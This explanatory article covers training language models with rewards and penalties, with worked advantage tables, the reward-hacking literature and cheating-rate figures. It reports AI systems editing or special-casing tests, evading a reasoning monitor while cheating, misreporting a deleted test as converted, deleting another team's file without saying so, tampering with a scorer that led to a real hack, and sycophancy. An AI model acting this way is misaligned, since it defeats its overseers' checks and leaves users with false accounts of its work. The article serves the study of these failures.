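# Training compliance with rewards or penalties: how long it lasts and how it is gamed

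## What reward, penalty, durability and gaming mean

Training by consequences means changing a learner's behaviour by attaching good or bad consequences to it. The idea comes from psychology. *Operant Conditioning*, a textbook chapter by Spielman, Jenkins and Lovett, recounts how Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of effect": behaviour with satisfying results becomes more likely, and behaviour with unpleasant results less likely. B. F. Skinner built on it in the 1930s with experiments on rats and pigeons. Developers of AI systems now use a numerical version of this idea to get language models to follow rules. They can reward a model for following a rule or penalise it for breaking it, and either way they have to find out whether the good behaviour is genuine and whether it will last.

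A language model in training to repair software might receive a program with a bug, a description of the fault and some tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program works. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), developers usually build such exercises by taking a real software project as it stood before somebody fixed a known issue and pairing it with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The developer wants the bug fixed and forbids the model to edit the tests. But the model can also get a run with no failures by deleting the failing test or rewriting it to accept the wrong answer.

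Compliance is behaviour that follows a stated rule or intention, whatever the reason. A model told not to edit the tests complies even if it leaves them alone only because editing them never came up in its reasoning. A violation is behaviour that breaks the rule, whether or not anyone detects it, such as editing the tests unnoticed.

The developer can reward honest fixes, penalise test edits, or do both. A reward is a number that training assigns to a behaviour, and higher numbers make the behaviour more likely. A penalty is an amount that training subtracts from the reward when a monitor detects a violation. A monitor is any human or automatic check that labels behaviour as compliant or violating during training.

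### Psychology's four-way table

Psychologists divide consequences more finely, using "positive" to mean adding something and "negative" to mean taking something away. "Reinforcement" makes a behaviour more common and "punishment" makes it less common. The examples here come from Spielman and colleagues.

| | Behaviour rises (reinforcement) | Behaviour falls (punishment) |
|---|---|---|
| **Something added (positive)** | A dolphin gets a fish for a flip, and flips more often | A teacher scolds a student for texting in class, and the texting drops off |
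| **Something removed (negative)** | A car's alarm stops when the driver buckles up, and the driver buckles up more often | A parent takes away a toy after misbehaviour, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer |

These words describe effects, regardless of intent. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, a review of dog-training research, defines reinforcement and punishment purely by whether the behaviour becomes more or less probable afterwards. A scolding that leaves the texting unchanged is therefore not a punishment in the technical sense, however unpleasant it was. The review also mentions a long-running dispute over whether the distinction between adding and removing is useful.

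Machine-learning papers use "negative reinforcement" differently from psychologists. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for giving wrong answers a score of −1 so that the model produces fewer of them, which a psychologist would call punishment. In psychology, negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more common by removing something unpleasant, as when a seatbelt alarm stops once the driver buckles up. *ResRL* (2026) still uses "negative sample reinforcement" for suppressing bad responses. Animal trainers have had similar trouble with the term, which *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* attributes to the everyday sense of "negative" as harmful. Using "penalty" for a score that discourages a behaviour avoids this confusion.

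### How a language model learns from a score

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. The policy, meaning the learner's rule for choosing actions, is for a language model just this distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning changes it in a loop:

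1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A program, or another model, gives each response a reward.
3. Training computes each response's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline, usually the average of other responses to the same prompt.
4. Training adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable. Then the loop starts again with fresh responses.

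Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common form of this loop. It takes the baseline from the group of responses itself, where the older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model, of about the same size, to estimate one. For rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

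Suppose the coding model writes four responses to one bug. One is an honest fix, two are honest attempts that fail, and one passes by editing the tests, which the monitor catches. The formula gives these results under four scoring rules, with the reward before the arrow and the advantage after it.

| Scoring rule | Honest fix | Each failed attempt | Test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing the tests | 1 → +1.00 | 0 → −1.00 | 1 → +1.00 |
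| 1 for an honest fix | 1 → +1.73 | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → −0.58 |
| −1 for a test edit | 0 → +0.58 | 0 → +0.58 | −1 → −1.73 |
| 1 for an honest fix, −1 for a test edit | 1 → +1.41 | 0 → 0.00 | −1 → −1.41 |

If only passing the tests counts, training reinforces editing the tests exactly as much as honestly fixing the program. Rewarding only honest fixes discourages test edits even without a penalty, but no more than it discourages honest failures. A penalty alone strongly discourages test edits but scores honest failures the same as fixes, so the model learns not to edit the tests and learns nothing about repairing programs. Only the combined rule, which rewards honest fixes and penalises test edits, scores all three differently.

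Advantages are relative, which blurs the line between reward and penalty. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the usual convention for right-or-wrong tasks, which is to score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one either 0 or −1. Under GRPO's formula, the choice between 0 and −1 makes no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shift or stretch of the scores. Withholding a reward and imposing a penalty are then the same signal. They differ when there are three or more kinds of outcome, as in the table, or when the training method skips the normalising.

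In animals, though, withholding a reward may not work the same way as a penalty. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* reports that omitting a reward acted more like a reinforcer of inaction than a punisher of action, while a puff of air clearly punished action. This is a reason to be careful when applying findings about "punishment" in animals to models.

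Group scoring also teaches the model nothing when every response gets the same score. If all four responses edit the tests and the monitor catches every one, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Know What You Know* (2026) handles a similar case, where every answer in the group is wrong, by giving each response a fixed advantage of −1.

Training can also only reward what the model already does occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular sentence. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Animal trainers get around this problem by "shaping", or rewarding rough approximations first and then closer ones.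 Clay and colleagues found that partial credit can do the same for language models. So if a bug is so hard that the coding model never produces an honest fix, a reward for honest fixes has nothing to reinforce.

### Other ways to train, and the leash

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, such as honest repairs, and raises their probability without needing scores. Clay and colleagues ran this procedure in reverse to push the probability of a target answer to nearly zero.

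Preference training uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Pairing an honest fix, marked as better, with an edit to the tests would encourage the fix and discourage the edit in a single step.

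Many recipes add a term based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence between the current model and its starting point, so a larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL term keeps the model near the kind of responses that the scoring model can judge accurately, and keeps its responses varied. Some recipes, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the term.

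The KL term limits every change to a model, good or bad, so it is a poor substitute for a rule. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a small coding model on 3,000 examples of cheating and 8,000 honest ones, which made shortcuts easy for it to find. They then trained it for 160 steps on exercises with exploitable tests. Cheating began rising sharply at step 72 with no countermeasure and at step 83 with a KL term. By the last ten steps, about two thirds of responses in both runs involved cheating.

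### Proxy rewards, gaming and monitors

The developer wants correct code, but training uses a test result as the score. The score used in training is called the proxy reward, and the true reward is the score that would measure what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares the two by running the same code through a leaky evaluator, whose verdict feeds into the reward, and a strict one used only for auditing. Code that passes the leaky evaluator but fails the strict one has been rewarded without being correct.

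Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on a proxy reward without achieving what the designer wanted the reward to measure. One way is to edit the tests, and Gui lists others, such as special-casing the test inputs or exiting early with a success status. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

The rule against editing tests is itself only a stand-in for what the developer wants. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so models could pass only by taking a shortcut. Some models followed the instruction to leave the test files alone but defeated its purpose by writing code that recognised the exact test and returned the expected result.

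A monitor's detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of violations it catches. Its false alarm rate is the share of compliant behaviour it wrongly flags. A model keeps its full reward for a test edit that the monitor misses, and it can lose the reward for an honest fix that the monitor flags. Measuring the detection rate requires a set of known violations, which ImpossibleBench supplies. Language models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on its short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger projects with many files. These figures date from 2025 and will have changed since, but the gap between easy and hard cases is more useful than the exact numbers. Because monitors miss some cheating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own monitor's counts as lower bounds.

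A developer can penalise a flagged response or use screening, which leaves it out of training. Another option is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, then removes that instruction when the model is in use, hoping the model will associate the behaviour with the permission.

### Does compliance rise, is it real, and does it last?

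People often run these three questions together, and a single falling curve of detected violations can seem to answer all of them.

It is easiest to check whether compliance rises. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a coding model with a monitor that looked for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online, and penalised them. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model passed using a flagged shortcut was 28.57% when trained without the monitor and 0.56% with it, while the share passed without a flag rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes fell, so the problem would not have been visible from the proxy reward alone.

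But "clean" in those figures means only that the monitor flagged nothing, so any shortcut it misses counts as an honest success. The team updated the monitor as new shortcuts appeared, which reduces the problem, but the monitor can still miss some. Confirming that compliance is real requires a check that is not used in training.

In one run by Lu and colleagues, a monitor read the model's reasoning along with its code, and a flag cancelled the reward. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the violations, so a developer who watched only its flags would have seen almost no cheating. An independent check of the code found cheating in 68% of responses over the last ten steps, slightly more than with no penalty. Because cheating overall did not become rarer, the penalty did not punish it by psychology's definition. It reduced only the cheating that the monitor could detect.

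Durability is how far learned compliance persists when the rewards or penalties stop, the situation changes or training continues on something else. Extinction, a narrower term from psychology, is the decline of a learned behaviour once the consequence that maintained it stops, as when employees stop turning up after their wages stop. Unlike an animal, which keeps learning after the food runs out, a language model usually has fixed weights once training ends, so the absence of rewards alone does not weaken its compliance. The risks to its compliance are unfamiliar situations and further training.

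Held-out tasks, which the model never saw in training, test whether compliance holds in unfamiliar situations. When Lu and colleagues based the penalty on what the code did when it ran, instead of on a monitor's reading of it, they found no cheating on 120 held-out tasks, even though the loopholes were still open. That is good evidence that compliance carried over to new tasks of a similar kind. It doesn't show that compliance would survive further training, because a model could complete all 120 tasks without cheating and still start editing tests after a later round of training that rewards only a passing result.

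## Documented cases of systems gaming their training signal

Many systems gamed their training signal before the coding model that edits its tests, some of them long before language models existed. The best-known ones gamed a reward. Penalties have gone wrong too, but usually in duller ways that get less attention, so a designer who looks only at the famous cases could easily conclude that penalties are safer.

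### Rewards that paid for the wrong thing

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they used the game's points as the reward, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which the AI Incident Database reprints, reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. OpenAI reports that the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

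Google DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward, which gives partial credit as an animal trainer does. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based reward, the designer assigns every position a value, called its potential, and each move earns the new position's potential minus the old one's. For the boat, the potential could be the distance covered along the track. Driving forward would then earn points and driving back would lose the same number, so circling back to the same spot would add up to zero (in the simple case where later points count as much as earlier ones). In CoastRunners, the boat earned points from the targets each time it circled and never lost any.

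A simulated robot arm gamed its reward in a similar way. Its designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one. As a step towards that, they gave it a fixed reward once the underside of the red block was more than about 3 cm up, which would normally mean the arm had lifted it. The arm flipped the block over instead, so that the underside faced upwards. Stacking the block upside down would have earned the same reward, but flipping it was easier.

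Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People who play CoastRunners mostly try to race and pick up points on the way to the finish, so a high score is a fair sign of a good race. The agent tried ways of steering that no racer would bother with, and some of them scored well without any racing. The law applies whether the target is a number to raise or a number to lower.

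### Checkers that a model can alter or get around

Unlike the boat, which could exploit the game's scoring but not rewrite it, coding agents can often edit the tests that score them, because the tests sit in the same folders as the program. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that developers who turned to reinforcement learning for software tasks have begun to encounter reward hacking during training and must design the tasks carefully to prevent it.

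In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a set of programming problems in which agents could easily cheat by editing the tests or writing the expected answers straight into the program. They compared three ways of catching this: extra tests that the agent never saw, a language model acting as judge, and a simple check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the extra tests added very little. The problems were short, though, and the ImpossibleBench monitors also did well on short problems but much worse on large projects.

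Some shortcuts don't involve tampering with the checker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks in which they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information left around the task, or tamper with the evaluation functions. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for a related problem, in which an agent solves a test problem with information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, an agent might look up the published fix for a bug. The fix is correct and the tests are unaltered, but the result does not show whether the agent can repair software.

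METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The same models showed that they knew users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. This suggests that models do not cheat only because they misunderstand the task, so clearer instructions alone may not solve the problem. It also makes asking a model whether it would cheat a poor test of whether it will.

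This behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a set of tests. The agent failed to convert one and deleted it. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, but told the user in its summary that it had converted the tests and didn't mention the deletion.

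The most serious known case occurred in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents looking for a way to deceive or tamper with the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark ended up hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, 62.8%.

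Gray Swan's definition of "cheating" is fairly broad. Faisal lists three kinds: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free up the space, and it did not need to tamper with a scorer to do so. AISI's narrower definition covers going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent could cheat by Gray Swan's definition but not by AISI's, so the two organisations' percentages are not directly comparable.

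The figures are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

Even the best score may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 such chances a day would cheat five or six times a week.

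Gray Swan also says that models often learn this behaviour in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. That is plausible, but the tracker tests finished models, so its percentages can't show whether a low score came from better tasks, better monitors, penalties, or a mixture of these. They do show that a high rate of cheating is avoidable.

### Approval as a reward

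Many developers train models on people's judgements of which response is better, and a model can score well by pleasing the person judging. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, much as passing tests is a proxy for working code. The developer wants responses that are true and useful. If people tend to give slightly better ratings to responses that agree with them, training will make agreement more common, including agreement with false claims.

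Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, even towards someone whose ideas are wrong or dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI looked for it in 2025, when they tested each other's public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that it occurred regularly in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes confirmed delusions. These are old models, and the tests used artificial scenarios.

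The tests also measured behaviour without tracing its cause. A model could learn some of its agreeableness from polite human writing, before anybody rated its responses. To show that the ratings caused sycophancy, a developer would have to compare the same model before and after training on them, using questions with known answers and a user who insists on a wrong one. Without such a comparison, sycophancy is a less certain case of gaming than the boat, which visibly scored points without finishing the race.

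Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted 328 of them under sycophancy and 45 under test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints. The counts also depend on what users can see, and flattery is easier to see than changes to test files, which a user may never open.

### Penalties that models avoided in the wrong way

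A popular example of a gamed penalty is a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. The computer scientist Tom Murphy described it in 2013. His program analyzed a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game, picked out numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise as the person made progress, then searched for button presses that would make them rise further. It played Tetris badly. Just before the blocks reached the top, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

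This case is weaker evidence about training with penalties than it sounds. Murphy set no explicit penalty for losing, and the program searched a few moves ahead instead of learning from punishment. It paused because losing was the worst future it could find and pausing avoided it. The case still shows the kind of loophole to expect when a score discourages an outcome. Murphy wanted the program to avoid losing by playing well, but it could avoid losing just as reliably by stopping play.

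Krishnan and Evans (2025) ran into something similar in *RLNVR*, where they trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, to write social media posts about news articles. The reward, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, depended on how closely a post resembled earlier posts that had attracted likes, replies and reposts. They subtracted penalties for faults such as echoing the prompt.

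The model wrote varied posts for about the first 80 steps of a 347-step run. After step 100, all eight responses to each prompt were identical, and consisted of the article's title and a link. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model had learned that identical responses were safe, because they produce no training signal. The lack of a signal would explain why the model kept producing titles and links, but not why it started. It probably started because, while the responses still varied, the bare title scored a little better than posts that risked a penalty.

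They then added a penalty for responses that were too similar to each other. The model stopped producing identical posts and began repeating phrases within a single post, so they penalized repetition too. As they added more penalties, the model began echoing its prompt, and eventually it reproduced the instructions it had received throughout training.

A made-up example with penalties of the listed size shows how this can happen. Suppose a lively post earns a reward of 0.5 but triggers penalties of 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for a suspicious pattern and 0.1 for similarity. Each penalty is reasonable by itself, but together they cancel the reward. A dull line that earns 0.1 and triggers no penalties scores higher, so training makes the dull line more likely.

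Krishnan and Evans responded by cutting the penalties by 60–75% and rewording the instructions. They recommend keeping the largest possible total penalty below half of a typical reward. This threshold is best treated as a rough guess, because they changed several things at once and ran no controlled comparison. They also give 0.85 both as the total penalty that caused the trouble and as the total after they had reduced it from 2.8. If 0.85 was the repaired setting, it was well over half of a typical reward. It is still plausible that smaller penalties help, since large ones can outweigh a reward.

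A cleaner experiment used length penalties, which subtract more from a model's reward the longer its response gets. Developers use them to stop models from rambling. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most sentences had a longer and a shorter correct version, such as "she said that he left" and "she said he left". People use both, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

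With no length penalty and no KL term, how often the model used the short version depended on the random seed and ranged from never to always. With any length penalty, every run ended up using the short version almost always, including over 98% of the time in the two kinds of sentence with an optional "that". A KL term, which holds the model near its starting point, made the change more gradual. The habit also spread to phrases not used in this training, such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread less to unrelated grammar, where one of four constructions shifted without the KL term and none shifted with it.

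This counts as gaming if the developer meant the length penalty to make text easier to read, but not if the developer only wanted fewer words. The penalty was a poor proxy for ease of reading, because dropping optional words can make a sentence harder to follow. Checking only for correct answers would have missed this, since the model still completed its task correctly. Clark and colleagues found other hard-to-read features in the writing of leading models. They suspect that a similar pressure towards brevity caused them, but could not test this on the training of those models.

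In one run, Lu and colleagues cancelled the reward whenever a monitor raised a flag. The flags almost disappeared, but the cheating continued.

### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, give a definition that covers rewards and penalties alike. Write J(π) for the average total score that a policy π earns. A proxy reward is hackable, relative to the true reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

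J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

For example, suppose the coding model's true reward is 1 for an honest fix, 0 for an honest failure and −1 for a test edit, because a false success is worse than an admitted failure. Suppose also that the monitor catches every test edit. The table compares three policies under the true reward and three possible proxies.

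| Policy | Honest fixes / failures / test edits | True reward | Proxy: 1 for passing | Proxy: 1 for an honest fix | Proxy: −1 for a test edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| B | 70% / 0% / 30% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| C | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Moving from A to B raises both reward proxies and lowers the true reward, so both are hackable. Even the reward for honest fixes is hackable, because it gives a test edit the same score as an honest failure, so a policy can replace all its failures with test edits without lowering this reward. The penalty proxy correctly scores B below A. But moving from A to C raises the penalty proxy from −0.1 to 0 while the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0, because the model in C avoids every penalty by never fixing anything. Combining the honest-fix reward with the penalty reproduces the true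 reward exactly and closes both loopholes as long as the monitor misses nothing.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that choose their actions with some randomness), two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives every policy the same score, so it provides no training signal. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so in practice almost any useful proxy for them is hackable under this definition.

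The result is milder when the choice of policies is limited. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists. If the model could only always fix, always fail or always edit the tests, the reward for honest fixes would never rank a worse policy above a better one, though it would not distinguish between the two bad ones. A developer choosing between a few finished models also has a limited set of policies.

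The theorem is about what is possible, so a hackable proxy may still work well if training never gets near the bad policies. This also limits the theorem's use in choosing between rewards and penalties, because almost every realistic example of either is hackable and the theorem does not establish which a system is more likely to exploit during training.

### Are rewards easier to game than penalties?

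Rewards are arguably easier to game than penalties. A model that never triggers a penalty already has the best possible score, zero, so it can't gain anything more by looking for tricks. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the agent kept earning points for as long as it kept circling. Most of the famous cases also involve rewards.

But the limit depends on how the designer set up the score, and rewards can have one too. A reward for passing tests can stop at 1, and coding models still game it. The famous cases are also a biased sample. Developers usually use a reward to teach the main task, so there are more rewards to game, and people are more likely to retell the story of a burning boat going in circles than that of a model writing boring posts. A system that games a penalty typically does less than it should, which people can easily mistake for a lack of ability.

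The alternative view is that gaming depends on the gap between the proxy and the intention, whether the score is a reward or a penalty. The table supports this. Adding 1 to every score in the penalty column turns the penalty into a reward for leaving the tests alone, and policy C still scores highest.

The sign of the score matters when the system controls how long it keeps collecting scores. Suppose a designer wants an agent to finish a race quickly, so the agent loses 1 point per second until the episode ends, and crashing ends it. Crashing after 10 seconds loses 10 points and finishing after 60 seconds loses 60, so crashing scores higher. If the agent gains 1 point per second instead, it scores highest by never finishing.

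The evidence fits the second view better, with that exception. The penalty cases show that penalties can be gamed too. They don't show whether rewards or penalties are gamed more often, because none of these studies compared an equivalent reward and penalty on the same task with the same checker. Whether a signal is a reward or a penalty seems to be a better guide to how it will be gamed. With a reward, a designer should look for easy ways to collect it, and with a penalty, for easy ways to avoid it, such as stalling, saying less or hiding the violation.

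An exploitable gap in the training signal does not always lead to gaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce gaming deliberately, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than the researchers expected. Qwen models learned to exploit the tests very slowly unless explicitly told to look for exploits. In separate fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models picked up a general tendency to cheat on coding problems much more readily. This fits the earlier finding by Clay and colleagues that training can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and it may be why Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on examples of cheating. The same badly protected tests could therefore lead to much more gaming in one model than in another.

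## Choosing between reward and penalty: what each does to a model

Even with a perfect monitor, a developer has to decide whether to reward a model for following a rule or penalise it for breaking one. Under some training methods the choice makes no difference, because the two are mathematically equivalent, but under others it changes which behaviour scores best or how varied the model's behaviour stays.

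### When reward and penalty are the same signal

Suppose the coding model writes eight responses to one bug. Six leave the tests alone and two edit them. The developer could score compliance as 1 and violations as 0, which looks like a reward, or score compliance as 0 and violations as −1, which looks like a penalty.

| Scores (compliant, violating) | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of each compliant response | Advantage of each violation |
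|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, −1 | −0.25 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Rewards and penalties produce identical advantages, so using either one alone makes compliance more likely and violations less likely.

The advantages depend on how common each behaviour is. Within a group, the positive advantages and the negative ones always add up to totals of equal size. If two of eight responses break the rule, each violation's advantage is therefore three times as large as each compliant response's, with the opposite sign. If only one of the eight broke the rule, its advantage would be −2.65.

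To make group scoring lean towards rewards or penalties, a developer has to move the baseline after taking the average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the formula for a version that skips the division by the standard deviation:

A_i = r_i − (group average + δ).

With δ at zero, each compliant response in the example gets +0.25 and each violation gets −0.75. With δ at 0.05, they get +0.20 and −0.80, so the downward pushes total 1.6 and the upward ones total 1.2. A negative δ shifts training towards rewards instead.

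### When an episode can end early

The equivalence holds only if every response's score shifts by the same amount. It fails for agents scored at every step, such as the racer that scored higher by crashing early, because the same shift per step changes the total more in a long episode than in a short one.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step to encourage it to work quickly. The lawful route takes ten steps. A violation ends the episode after two steps and carries a further 5-point penalty.

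| Score per step | Lawful route (10 steps) | Violation (2 steps, then −5) | Better-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −7 | Violation |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | Lawful route |

Adding 1 point to the reward for every step reverses the agent's preference, even though the penalty for the violation stays at 5 points. The violation saves eight steps, so it earns a higher total whenever the deduction per step exceeds 0.625 points. Subtracting a group average would not fix this, because the change raises the compliant total by 10 and the violating total by 2.

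The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that common methods had biased reward functions, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces the bias to the end of the episode, which implicitly scores zero. The agent therefore scores higher by stopping when further steps would score negative, and by continuing when they would score positive.

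*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test for bias towards ending an episode early. The agent can move back and forth between two positions until time runs out, or step into a third position that ends the episode. One version of the task gives a reward of +1 for every step, and the other gives −1. An algorithm biased towards stopping early does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version. A good result on only one version could therefore come from bias rather than learning.

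One remedy is to also deduct points for the steps that a violation skips. In the example, the penalty for breaking the rule would then be 2 points for the steps taken, 8 for the steps skipped and 5 for the violation itself. That totals 15, compared with 10 for the lawful route. Adding 1 to every step would raise both totals by 10 and leave the gap at 5. Kostrikov and colleagues took a related approach and learned a score for the end state instead of assuming it was zero. *Addressing reward bias* argues that this does not handle tasks with several possible endings, only some of which complete the task. This matters for rules because a lawful finish and a violation can both end an episode and need different scores.

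The potential-based rewards from the boat-race example have a similar condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that such rewards leave the best policies unchanged. When episodes can end, this holds only if the final potential's contribution to the total reward does not depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to ensure this is to give every final position a potential of zero. A flat bonus or penalty per step fails the condition because an agent can change its total by choosing when to stop.

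Developers of language-model agents still use per-step penalties, usually with limits. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to plan how to make a chemical from simpler ones. The first 20 calls to its prediction model carry no penalty. Each later call adds a penalty of 0.02, and the total is capped at 0.3, which the agent reaches at 35 calls. Without the cap, the penalty would keep growing during a long search and give the agent a reason to quit.

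*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains a research agent, penalises failed runs that stop after very few tool calls. But its formula doesn't let the reward fall below zero, so the penalty can only take away partial credit or a bonus. It has no effect on a run that would have scored zero anyway.

### When training has no group average

Some methods subtract a fixed baseline instead of the group's average, or subtract nothing. If the model trains on its own fresh responses, a fixed baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can still change what the learner ends up doing.

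In a "bandit" problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and gets a payoff. In one experiment, the better action paid 1 and the worse action paid 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turned these into 2 and 1, so training reinforced whichever action the learner tried. A learner that happened to try the worse action became more likely to try it again, and some learners settled on it permanently. In sets of 100 runs, this permanent error occurred in 5%, 14% or 22% of runs, and was more common with larger updates.

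A high baseline has the opposite effect. It makes most scores negative, so the learner moves away from the action it just took and keeps trying alternatives. In a problem where three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, every run with a high baseline found the best action, while some runs with a low baseline settled on the second best. Learning could be slower with the high baseline.

These are toy problems, and Chung and colleagues mainly used natural policy gradient, which makes especially large changes after unlikely actions. They proved a more reassuring result for ordinary policy gradient on the two-action problem. But they also saw similar effects of the baseline in larger tasks with several steps.

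Value-based learners, which estimate the future score of each action and usually pick the highest, show the same tendency for a different reason. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that shifting every reward by a constant is equivalent to starting with different estimates. If all scores are negative, the learner explores because untried actions, with estimates near zero, rank above familiar ones, while all-positive scores reverse that ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested negative and positive shifts on a learner that adjusted another algorithm's settings while that algorithm ran. Every negative shift beat every positive one, although the benefit faded on the largest problem shown.

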